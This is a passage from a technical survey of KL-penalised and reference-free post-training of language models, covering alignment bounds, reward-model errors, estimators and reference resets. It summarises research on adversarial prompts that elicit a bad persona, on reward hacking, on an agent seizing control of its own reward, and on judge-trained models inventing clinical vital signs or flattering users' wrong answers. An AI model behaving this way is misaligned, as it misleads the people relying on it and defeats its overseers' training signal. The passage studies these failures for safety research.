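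Their main theorem makes two assumptions about P₋. Its average score must be at or below some negative number γ after every possible prompt. It must also stay distinguishable from P₊: in text drawn from P₋, each new sentence must supply on average more than d nats of evidence that P₋ produced it, however long the text already is. Then for any ε above zero, some prompt brings the expected score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, and the prompt needs no more than about

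[ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] / d

sentences. The proof relies on Bayesian updating. As the prompt fills with sentences typical of P₋, the odds that the text comes from P₋ grow exponentially, and the model continues accordingly. If α is one in a million, d is 5 and ε is 0.1, four sentences are enough. If α is one in a trillion, it takes seven. Drawing 1,000 responses and keeping the best-behaved one adds less than two sentences to the bound.

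Under these assumptions, training that makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it can't make a model safe against every prompt. The theorem doesn't imply that ordinary prompts will trigger the behaviour. Wolf and colleagues also point out that it takes a longer prompt to make a better-aligned model misbehave, so limiting prompt length could in theory act as a safeguard.

The mixture itself is a mild assumption, since any distribution can be split into two parts. The requirement that P₋ behave badly after every prompt is much stronger, and it rules out a persona that stops being rude when a user asks it to.

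Wolf and colleagues could not extract a real component, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used its sentences as prompts for the original. The original model's behaviour deteriorated within a few sentences, roughly as their estimates of α and d predicted. They also estimated that d was about five times larger for the chat model than for the pretrained model. They conjecture that preference training makes bad behaviour less likely but easier for a prompt to single out.

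### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a limit that holds for any alignment algorithm with a fixed base model and reward. The limit relies on an ideal reward model, but real reward models contain errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error, and examines whether a KL penalty can prevent training from raising X instead of V.

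How much a small KL divergence from the reference model can raise expected reward depends on how quickly high rewards become rare under that model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential function of t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, a policy can have both an arbitrarily high expected reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The result requires the reward to depend only on the finished text, as it normally does in preference training.

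One can construct such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of responses that score above it to c/t. Expected reward then rises by roughly c or more, because a fraction c/t of the responses now score above t. Suppose the original probability of exceeding t is 1/t³ and c is 10. With t = 10,000, that probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 0.001, and the two-outcome formula gives a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. With t = 1 million, the same gain requires only 0.0003 nats. If the original probability of exceeding t fell as e⁻ᵗ instead, a gain of 10 would require about 10 nats however high the threshold.

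When V has light tails, a policy with almost no divergence can't improve V by much. Nearly all of the extra reward must then come from the error X, whether or not X is related to V. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once people aim at it. The derivation of the exponential tilt requires a finite Z(x), so it doesn't cover this case.

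The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case V might grow too. They consider the failure more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target.

Light-tailed errors give a much better result, at least if they are also independent of true value. If V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, lowering β towards zero then raises the optimal policy's expected V without limit.

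Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose V is normally distributed with mean zero, and the reward model makes large, normally distributed errors only when V is between −1 and 1. The errors are light-tailed and have mean zero at every value of V. Yet as one selects responses with higher and higher measured rewards, their average V approaches zero, because mediocre responses with large errors come to outnumber the excellent ones.

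Selecting responses above a threshold, as a quantilizer does, doesn't avoid the problem of heavy-tailed errors either. Under slightly stricter conditions, including independence and an error tail sufficiently heavier than V's, raising the threshold eventually returns the average V to its starting value. A quantilizer still limits the harm then, but it may provide no benefit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences to which the larger model gave unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a deviation of over 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so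 it can't rule out more extreme errors.

Reward models with light tails have still failed in other ways. In earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, true reward fell once training against a learned reward had gone far enough. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on true value, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why preference training has worked as well as it has.

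A reward with an upper limit rules out catastrophic Goodhart. Pass-or-fail rewards for checkable tasks have such a limit, though a model can still exploit a faulty test. Capping a reward can also introduce a new error. For example, if a developer clips a trading agent's profits and losses, every loss beyond the limit gets the same penalty, so the agent has no incentive to keep such a loss from growing.

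### When the reference model is an imperfect imitator

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem with the reference model. Suppose a developer trusts certain people never to take some dangerous action, trains a model to imitate them, and then penalises an agent for diverging from the imitator. If the imitator takes the action once in a million times, an agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because they never take the action.

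Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction, which combines the predictions of every computable model, gives more weight to models with shorter programs, and updates the weights on what it observes. Suppose an event occurs for the first time in the agent's history. For any target below the maximum expected utility, calculated using the imitator's predictions, there is a policy that exceeds the target while keeping its total divergence from the imitator within a fixed limit. That limit depends on the length of the program needed to specify the utility function, the new event and a number that encodes the target, with a small constant added.

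The proof pairs each predictor in the mixture with a slightly longer program. The longer program makes identical predictions until the new event occurs, and from then on it predicts that the person will pursue the agent's reward. Earlier observations fit both programs equally well, so the longer one keeps a share of the weight that depends only on its extra length. If the extra code were 20 bits long, this share would be about one in a million. The agent could then switch to the reward-seeking policy with a total deviation of at most 13.9 nats, however long it followed that policy.

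More training data raises the limit by making new events harder to describe, but it helps little. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem is worrying if an agent can get near-maximal reward only through dangerous actions, such as taking control of its own reward, and is capable enough to find them.

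Cohen and colleagues say the main limitation of their negative results is that nobody can run Solomonoff induction. A neural network might give such policies far less probability, and reinforcement learning might never discover them. Cohen and colleagues therefore ran an experiment to test whether parts of the argument apply to a real model.

In one experiment, an agent played a teacher in a conversation, with the Mixtral base model as the student, and was rewarded when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive in sentiment. Mixtral was also the reference model, and the agent's design capped its total divergence from that model at either 10 or 20 nats. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

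The agent allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base model learned to say nothing. The student tended to stay silent too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added little more. The 10-nat agent stayed silent less reliably. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the base model's transcripts to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

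A deviation of ten nats is enough to make a behaviour certain when it would otherwise occur in one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that, even once in 22,000 real conversations, a teacher would keep silent when a student says "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's, though they could not directly measure its distance from human behaviour. The experiment also does not test part of the theory, because silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to maximising reward.

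Lengthening the conversations while keeping the same total budget lowered the divergence per token but didn't make silence rarer. Silence was about as frequent as in shorter conversations when the budget was 10 nats, and more frequent when it was 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track total divergence instead of divergence per token.

Their remedy is a more cautious imitator, taken from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set of plausible predictors and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator requests help from a person. If the set includes an accurate model of the trusted person, any agent within a given divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the person. The imitator then gives zero probability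 to any action the person would never take, and so does any such agent.

In theory, the requests for help become rare over time. But the method takes too much computation to run exactly, and Cohen and colleagues know of no good approximation, so they couldn't test it. They also acknowledge that keeping an agent close to human behaviour may limit what it can achieve.

### Checking the responses that training will amplify

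Another option is to keep the reference model and correct the reward where its errors would do the most damage. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) used the exponential tilt to decide which responses experts should check. In their setting, a developer trains a model against a cheap AI judge but can afford a small number of expert labels to correct the judge first.

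The usual practice is to label typical outputs of the current model. If the judge overrates a response that occurs once in 1,000 outputs, a small sample will probably miss it, but training against the judge can still make it common. An alternative, envelope sampling, starts with a range of rewards close to the current judge's and the tilted model that each would produce. It takes the highest probability that any of these models gives each response, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. Experts label responses drawn from the resulting distribution, which minimises the worst-case factor by which errors on the labelled sample could understate the damage after training.

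Computing it requires only the response probabilities of a model already trained against the uncorrected judge. But the guarantee assumes that training produces an exact tilt and that both the true reward and the corrected judge are close to the uncorrected judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues say that developers usually can't verify the closeness assumption.

They tested the method by training Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes, using a judge that rewarded completeness and therefore overrated notes with invented vital signs. Eight labelled notes guided each revision of the judge's instructions. Before training, the model invented three or more vital signs in 1.6% of its notes. After 128 DPO updates, it did so in 19.8% when the labelled notes were typical ones and 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, provided the labels and final ratings in place of physicians,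 so the result depends on what it classified as invented.

A second test used trivia questions on which a user had endorsed a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement. Qwen3.8-27B initially chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and tilting it towards the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on typical answers still left the error rate above 33%, but 256 labels from envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1%. Since each question allowed only two answers, Dandapanthula and colleagues could calculate the tilted model exactly. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the choice of labels, but it does not show how closely a trained network would match the tilted model.

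## Theory and practice: training with no reference model

Some widely used training methods don't penalize moving away from a reference model. SFT never has, newer forms of preference training leave the reference model out of the loss, and many developers now switch off the KL penalty in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The starting model doesn't appear in any of these objectives, but the finished model can still depend on it a great deal because training begins from it.

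### Preference losses without a reference

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference model from the DPO loss. For one pair, the old and new losses are

DPO: −log σ( β log [π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

SimPO: −log σ( (β/n₁) log π(preferred) − (β/n₂) log π(rejected) − γ )

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses in tokens, and γ is a margin by which the preferred response should win. SimPO has no π_ref. It compares the average log-probability per token under the current model. Without the division by length, Meng and colleagues' models produced long, repetitive text.

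Dropping the reference model cut running time by about 20% and memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. Meng and colleagues also point out that DPO rewards a response for becoming more likely than it was under the reference model, while generation depends on how likely it is under the trained model. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO's implicit reward is poorly calibrated for responses the reference model rarely gives.

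Removing the reference model affects how much of the pretrained model's dispositions survives training. In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred tea to coffee. Suppose each answer is a single token, β is 1 and γ is zero. SimPO's loss is then smallest when the model recommends tea 60% of the time, whether it started at 10% or at 1%. With the KL penalty, the optimum was 14% for the model that started at 10% and 1.5% for the one that started at 1%.

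In practice, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's divergence from the starting model stayed "reasonably small". They attribute this to a low learning rate, varied preference data and the robustness of large language models. These are features of a particular training run, and the loss doesn't guarantee any of them. Meng and colleagues warn that a model could reach a low loss and still degenerate.

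Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, also removed the separate SFT stage. For each pair, their loss is

−log p(preferred) − λ log σ( log [odds(preferred) / odds(rejected)] )

where p is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities and the odds are p/(1 − p). The first term is ordinary imitation. Hong and colleagues added the second because imitation alone also makes bad answers more likely. When they trained a 350-million-parameter model only on preferred responses, the log-probability of the rejected ones rose along with them. With λ between 0.1 and 0.25 in their larger models, the method is mostly SFT with a mild push away from rejected responses, and it can start directly from a base model.

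### Reinforcement learning without the penalty

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. The difference, usually rescaled, is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The standard version also penalizes KL divergence from a frozen reference model.

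*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, removes that penalty on the grounds that preference training should keep a model close to where it started, but a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far away anyway. It also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, which leaves less room for exploiting errors in the reward. Qwen2.5-32B went from almost 0% to 50% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. DAPO's breakdown of this gain lists several other changes but not the removal of the penalty, so it doesn't show how much the removal helped.

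DAPO still limits each update through clipping, but this does not limit the total change over many updates. Once a token's probability has risen by 28% or fallen by 20% relative to the model that generated the samples, moving it further in the same direction brings no additional gain. The next round starts from the new probability, so about 19 rounds could take a token from 1% to near certainty.

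A KL penalty can have the same limitation if it measures divergence from the model that generated the latest samples. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used one when training models from scratch, and found that GRPO's errors increased without it when rewards were sparse. Such a penalty can stabilize training without keeping the model near its starting point.

Open recipes differ on whether to keep the penalty. *UloRL* (2025) followed DAPO in removing it. Ettinger and colleagues removed it for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, which they described as common practice, and reported no over-optimisation or instability as a result. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removed it because the trained model and a reference model didn't both fit into the memory of two GPUs.

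*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the KL penalty but varies its strength by subject, and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, describes a KL term in both the Kimi team's recipe and REINFORCE++. Olmo 3 drops the penalty from reinforcement learning but still uses a reference model in its DPO stage.

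The penalty may have little effect on the trained task and more on everything else. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), Qwen3-1.7B trained with GRPO averaged 53.4% on five benchmarks with the penalty and 54.0% without it. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) measured how well models still predicted their midtraining data. Stronger penalties reduced the decline in prediction but lowered mathematical performance. Mixing midtraining data into the reinforcement learning worked better. The models predicted the data better than the base model did, without as large a loss in mathematics.

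*What Broke & Why* (2026) treats removing the penalty as riskier than Olmo 3's developers do. It describes runs in which the reward rises steadily while divergence from the base model grows and held-out scores fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends either a β of at least 0.001 with a fixed reference model, or stopping training earlier.

### A penalty in the code may have the wrong gradient

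Even a recipe that includes a KL penalty may not optimise the objective it names. Software can't sum over every possible response, so it estimates the divergence from sampled tokens. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimators. If ρ is a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current model, they are

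K1 = −ln ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

Both estimators have the correct average when the samples come from the current model, and K3 is less noisy. But training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights alters the loss fastest. Gradients are computed by automatic differentiation, software that tracks how each sampled token's estimate would change. It leaves out how the chance of drawing that token would change, so an estimator with the correct average can have the wrong gradient.

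Adding K1 directly to the loss is the clearest case. K1 equals ln π − ln π_ref, and since π_ref is fixed, it drops out of the gradient. The remaining term, the gradient of ln π, averages zero because probabilities sum to one. The penalty therefore adds noise but has no effect on the average gradient. When Shah and colleagues tried four values of β on mathematics problems, training became unstable at two of them for Qwen2.5-7B and at three for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

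GRPO popularised adding K3 to the loss. The gradient of K3 is the average of −ρ times the gradient of ln π. Weighting samples from the current model by ρ is equivalent to sampling from the reference model, so at each token this is the gradient of the forward KL divergence. This explains the accidental forward penalty that GX-Chen and colleagues warned about. Training was stable with K3 in the loss.

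Subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient, because the algorithm treats it as part of the score. In Shah and colleagues' tests, training this way was also stable, and the models did better both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain. Subtracting K3 from the reward made training collapse. DeepSeek-V3.2 instead corrects K3 by multiplying it by the ratio of the sample's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it.

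### How the starting model still affects the result

Without a penalty, any policy that always gives a highest-reward response maximizes expected reward. If several responses tie for the highest reward, the objective doesn't determine which of them the model will give. That depends on where training starts and how it proceeds.

The simplest case is the natural policy gradient, an idealised method that increases expected reward as fast as possible for a given amount of KL movement. Suppose the policy can adjust the probability of every response separately. Each probability then grows at a relative rate equal to that response's reward minus the current average reward r̄:

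d ln π_t(y) / dt = r(y) − r̄

Adding up these changes from time 0 to time t gives t × r(y), minus an amount that is the same for every response. Therefore

π_t(y) = π_0(y) exp(t r(y)) / Z_t

where Z_t makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the exponential tilt, with t in place of 1/β. In the earlier four-response example, stopping at t = 2 gives the column for β = 0.5, and stopping at t = 10 gives the column for β = 0.1. Equally rewarded responses keep their original odds throughout. The difference is that a penalty makes training settle at the tilt for the chosen β, whereas without one it keeps going until someone stops it.

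The ordinary gradient behaves differently. It adjusts the logits, which are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* shows that the odds between responses a and b then change according to

d ln [π(a) / π(b)] / dt = π(a) A(a) − π(b) A(b)

where A is the reward minus the average reward. Likely responses come up more often in sampling, so their advantages count for more. If a and b are equally good and better than average, the likelier one gains on the other. A better response can even lose ground. In the four-response example, the formula gives about 0.18 for the common response B and 0.00016 for D, which is better but rare, so B initially pulls ahead.

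A prompt might have one wrong answer with a probability of 60% and two correct answers at 30% and 10%. Solving the equations shows that the odds between the correct answers then rise from 3:1 to 8:1 when the error rate has fallen to 10%, and to 24:1 when it reaches 1%. The odds have no upper limit, but they grow more slowly than the exponential rate the paper suggests, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks as the error rate falls. This effect could help explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' models settled on one of two numbers that earned the same reward.

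The paper proposes dividing each reward by how often that outcome occurs. In the idealised case, probabilities then become proportional to rewards, wherever training started. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* instead proposes making the total push from a given reward finite. In a simple one-choice problem, this adds the rewards to the starting logits once and then stops, so the model keeps its initial leanings. The evidence from a small transformer playing the prisoner's dilemma was mixed, because the model didn't settle on a single move but seemed to drift towards choosing at random.

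These equations also assume that every response contributes to the gradient, but in a real run only sampled responses do. With 16 samples per prompt, as in DAPO, response D would initially appear in about one group in 625. If every sample in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes no gradient, so DAPO discards such groups. The probability of a response that is never sampled can change only indirectly, because other responses gain or lose probability or because training changes weights that it shares with them.

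*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) relates learning in small models to the number of successful groups a run samples. The learning curve kept its slope under ten of twelve changes to the training recipe. One exception was a KL penalty with β = 1, which made the curve steeper.

### Why on-policy training can stay close without a penalty

Training is on-policy when a model learns from its own current outputs. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that on-policy training disturbed a model's earlier abilities much less than SFT did, even with no KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a simple reward for success. For SFT on mathematics and chemistry, they trained the model to imitate correct answers from DeepSeek-R1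 and GPT-4o.

To make the comparison fair, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old abilities. They measured old abilities on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, truthfulness and programming. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no change on these benchmarks. SFT reached similar performance on the new task, but its benchmark scores fell substantially.

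The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task's prompts and weighted by the starting model's probabilities. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a toy task with a small image classifier. In the toy task, measures of how much the model's weights had changed explained at most 58%.

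The toy task also let Shenfeld and colleagues test the effect of the algorithm separately from the effect of the distribution it learns. The classifier had to indicate whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by outputting any digit of the same kind, so there were many perfect solutions. They calculated the perfect solution closest to the starting model and trained the classifier on it with SFT. This classifier forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. Imitation therefore doesn't have to cause forgetting, but arbitrary demonstrations can move a model far from where it started.

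A separate comparison on the chemistry task tested whether learning from wrong answers explained the difference between GRPO and SFT. Reinforcement learning that used only correct samples behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, trained with wrong answers from an external model, behaved like SFT. These results make on-policy sampling the likelier explanation and suggest that SimPO's small divergence in Meng and colleagues' experiments depended partly on their data and settings.

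Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradients converge to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. The proof treats training as repeatedly discarding the incorrect samples and then fitting the model to the rest. It allows imperfect fitting only if the errors add up to a finite total.

Ordinary gradient steps can violate that condition. In the example with two correct answers at 30% and 10%, the closest always-correct policy gives them 75% and 25%, with a divergence of 0.92 nats. The ordinary gradient instead pushes the likelier answer toward 100% and the other toward zero, with a divergence that approaches 1.20 nats, which is still fairly close. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem that the trained model stays close to the starting model, although they cover only moderate-sized models and measure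 abilities rather than values.

### Imitation, replay and a pretrained prior

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* explains why SFT can erase old behaviour. It represents a model as a mixture, with weight b on old behaviour and 1 − b on new behaviour. If the two never produce the same output, the loss from imitating only new data is ln[1/(1 − b)] plus a term that doesn't depend on b. The first term is 0.69 when b is 50%, 0.11 when b is 10%, and zero when b is zero. Minimising the loss therefore means abandoning the old behaviour completely, even if the model represents it perfectly. Replay prevents this by mixing old examples into the training data. If a fraction λ of the examples are old, the optimal b is λ.

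The same paper associates reverse KL with reinforcement learning and proves that minimising it preserves the old behaviour when the target distribution already includes that behaviour at the desired weight. The result therefore supports on-policy training with an anchor but provides little evidence about training without one. For one on-policy method, the paper finds that the old behaviour can still disappear if the KL anchor is too weak and the new behaviour receives more reward.

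*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) brings the starting model back into SFT by using a frozen copy, made before SFT, to weight each token in a demonstration. Some earlier methods weight each token by the probability the model currently gives it, so that unfamiliar tokens distort the model less. But those weights change during training. Tokens that start with high probabilities get larger updates and become even more likely, much as likely responses do under the ordinary policy gradient.

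Weighting by the frozen model's probabilities changes what the model learns when demonstrations continue the same text differently. Suppose two continuations are equally common in the demonstrations, but the frozen model gives them probabilities of 30% and 10%. Plain SFT has a target of 50% each. Multiplying by the frozen model's probabilities changes the target to 75% and 25%, which keeps that model's 3:1 odds. But if the demonstrations contain only one continuation, its target is 100% with or without the weights. PriFT therefore gives the starting model more influence but doesn't limit how far the trained model can move from it.

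In a test with Llama-2-7B and 10,000 medical questions, average accuracy was 31.4% before training, 33.4% after plain SFT and 35.8% with weights from the frozen model. Fine-tuning the frozen copy first, even on only 2,000 examples, made it much less useful. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, taking the weights from the frozen model instead of the current one raised pass@16 by almost 15 percentage points. These gains in ability don't show whether PriFT also preserves opinions or other dispositions.

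Dropping the reference model removes the bound on how far training can move a model, so no disposition is guaranteed to survive. Under the natural policy gradient, doubling the training time squares the factor by which the odds between two responses have changed, whereas training with a KL penalty stops changing the model once it reaches the optimum. The result still depends on the starting model, which affects which responses are sampled during training and which of several equally good answers the trained model favours. The lack of a KL penalty in a training recipe is therefore not evidence that the assistant has lost the dispositions it started with.

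## Theory and practice: training that updates its reference model

Developers can also keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with a newer copy of the model being trained. The penalty then keeps the model close to the latest reference rather than the original.

### Why developers replace the reference

A fixed reference model can stop training from making progress. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a long run of reinforcement learning. They set the KL weight β to only 0.0001, but found that the KL term could still come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates. They therefore replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimiser. Resetting the reference in this way brings the penalty back to zero (*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum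 Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, 2025).

A second reason comes from preference training. DPO learns from pairs of responses that usually came from an earlier model, and these resemble the current model's responses less and less as training changes it. In iterated DPO, developers sample new responses from the latest model, collect new judgements and train again. According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the latest model typically also becomes the next round's reference.

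*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) tests TR-DPO, which updates the reference model within a single DPO run, in two versions. A hard update copies the current model's weights into the reference every τ steps. A soft update moves the reference a little at every step, by setting its weights to α times the current model's weights plus (1 − α) times the reference's existing weights.

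### Tilting the same model repeatedly

Suppose each round reaches its exact optimum, which is the exponential tilt of that round's reference. If round k uses reward r_k, then

π_k(y) = π_{k−1}(y) exp(r_k(y)/β) / Z_k

Replacing π_{k−1} with its own formula, and so on back to the original model π_0, gives

π_K(y) = π_0(y) exp( [r_1(y) + … + r_K(y)] / β ) / (Z_1 × … × Z_K)

The rewards from successive rounds add up in the exponent. If all K rounds use the same reward r, the exponent is K r/β, the same as for a single round with β/K in place of β. One round can multiply the odds between two responses by at most exp(R/β), where R is the range of rewards, but K rounds can multiply them by up to exp(KR/β), which grows without limit as K increases.

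For example, suppose the odds of one response against another are 1 to 1,000, the rarer response earns 1 more point of reward, and β is 1. With a fixed reference, the odds settle at 2.7 to 1,000 however long training continues. If the reference is updated after each round, the odds reach 1.1 to 1 after seven rounds.

| Round | Odds of the rarer response | KL divergence from the previous round (nats) | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
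|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 20 to 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 148 to 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 1,097 to 1,000 | 0.12 | 2.92 |

The divergences of all seven rounds add up to only 0.28 nats, about a tenth of the actual distance from the original model. A developer who logged only the divergence from the current reference would therefore badly underestimate how far the model had moved from the original, even after summing the rounds.

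After any number of exact rounds, a response that started with zero probability still has zero probability, and two responses with the same total reward keep their original relative odds. But small biases in the reward compound over rounds. If a reward model gives one writing style 0.01 points too much and β is 0.1, one round raises that style's odds by about 10%, and fifty rounds multiply them by about 148.

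In the tea and coffee example, one round at β = 1 raised tea's share only from 10% to 14%, but each further round with a refreshed reference multiplies tea's odds by 1.5 again. Tea's share passes the raters' 60% in the seventh round, and reaches 86% after ten rounds and 99.7% after twenty. The final share depends on when training stops, much as it does in training without a penalty.

### What resets add when training is inexact

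Since K rounds of exact optimization at penalty β give the same result as one round at β/K, resetting the reference model can't reach any distribution that a weaker penalty couldn't. Any argument for resets has to rest on how real training reaches that distribution.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make that case in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. To get close to the maximum reward with a fixed reference, a developer must use a weak penalty, which also lets the model drift away from the reference. They construct a problem on which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six, but ordinary policy-gradient training at first drives that response's probability almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising. The number of steps needed to recover can grow exponentially as the developer aims closer to the maximum. A KL penalty towards the base model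 doesn't prevent this.

With frequent resets, the penalty can be strong enough to keep each round easy while the improvements still accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of steps grows only polynomially for an idealised version of PPO with these resets. Their full guarantee covers models that adjust weights on fixed features, so it applies to a large network only by analogy. They also constructed the bad case deliberately, although the same mechanism let the common response B pull ahead of the better response D in the earlier four-response example.

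Errors made in one round become part of the next round's reference, so each round has to be accurate. Huang and colleagues' theorem asks that every round end within

1 / [64 C K² ln(eK)]

nats of its exact optimum, where C is the average number of attempts the base model needs to produce a best response. For C = 6 and ten rounds, that is about 0.000008 nats. This accuracy is sufficient and may not be necessary. In return, the theorem guarantees that on most prompts no round gives the best responses less than half of their original probability. Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps before collecting new samples, which makes this sort of accuracy unlikely.

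Sampling error alone can break the rule about equal rewards, and it can eventually remove a disposition even if nobody rewards its loss. Suppose a model uses British spelling in half its responses, spelling has no effect on reward, and each round fits the model to 100 responses sampled from its predecessor. Chance typically moves the British share by about 5 percentage points in the first round. A fixed reference would keep pulling the share back towards 50%, but a refreshed one takes the new share as its starting point. After 20 rounds the typical deviation from 50% is about 21 points, and eventually one spelling disappears.

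### Refreshed references in preference training

Gorbatovski and colleagues' strongest results came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model that had gone through SFT. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a baseline's, ordinary DPO won 18.2% of comparisons after a correction for length. Hard updates every 32 steps raised this to 27.7%, and soft updates to 27.3%. The gains were smaller when training started from Llama 3 Instruct, which is post-trained. Hard updates raised the AlpacaEval figure from 40.3% to 42.8% and barely changed the score on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard. On both tasks tested with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, soft updates lost more comparisons against DPO than they won.

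They suggest that resets help by undoing a side effect of DPO. DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response along with the rejected one, which shifts probability to responses outside the data. As the gap between the two responses grows relative to the reference, the loss flattens and the shift becomes hard to reverse. A reset returns the gap to zero and makes the loss steep again. In a toy problem, the probability of responses outside the data rose under DPO and fell when the reference was updated.

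These experiments measured quality, while Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied character traits in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trait such as superstitious optimism, then ran repeated cycles of DPO in which the preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. When each cycle started from the previous checkpoint and used it as the reference, the trait often grew stronger with each cycle, and in some runs it became extreme. Restarting each cycle from the initial model mostly eliminated this growth. The trait still grew in one setting, which combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, but it stopped growing after the second cycle.

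The DPO formula helps explain the difference. For data of this kind, the reward that best fits the pairs is the logarithm of how much more likely a response is under the latest model than under the initial one. This logarithm measures the drift so far. At β = 1, a round of training that reached the formula's optimum would double the drift in the log-odds if the reference were the latest model, and leave it unchanged if the reference were the initial model. At smaller β, the formula predicts growth with either reference, so the short training must also have limited the traits' growth. Roe and colleagues changed the starting weights and the reference together, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed.

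### Self-play, Nash learning and several references at once

In iterated training, the model's own responses also determine what it is compared with. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analysed this loop for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that scores a response by how often raters prefer it to the sampled alternatives. They prove that when updates are aggressive and most samples come from the current model, the model can collapse onto the top answers if raters broadly agree on a ranking, as with tea. Under the same conditions, it can oscillate for ever if preferences are circular, for example if people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. When A is common, C wins most comparisons and becomes common, which then favours B. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence, and find similar behaviour in DPO.

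Nash learning treats such preferences as a game. Chen and colleagues describe its aim as finding the policy with the highest win rate against its worst-case opponent. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that methods in this family, which learn by comparing responses sampled from the policy, also imply updating the reference model. Some use a reference that combines the latest model with the original.

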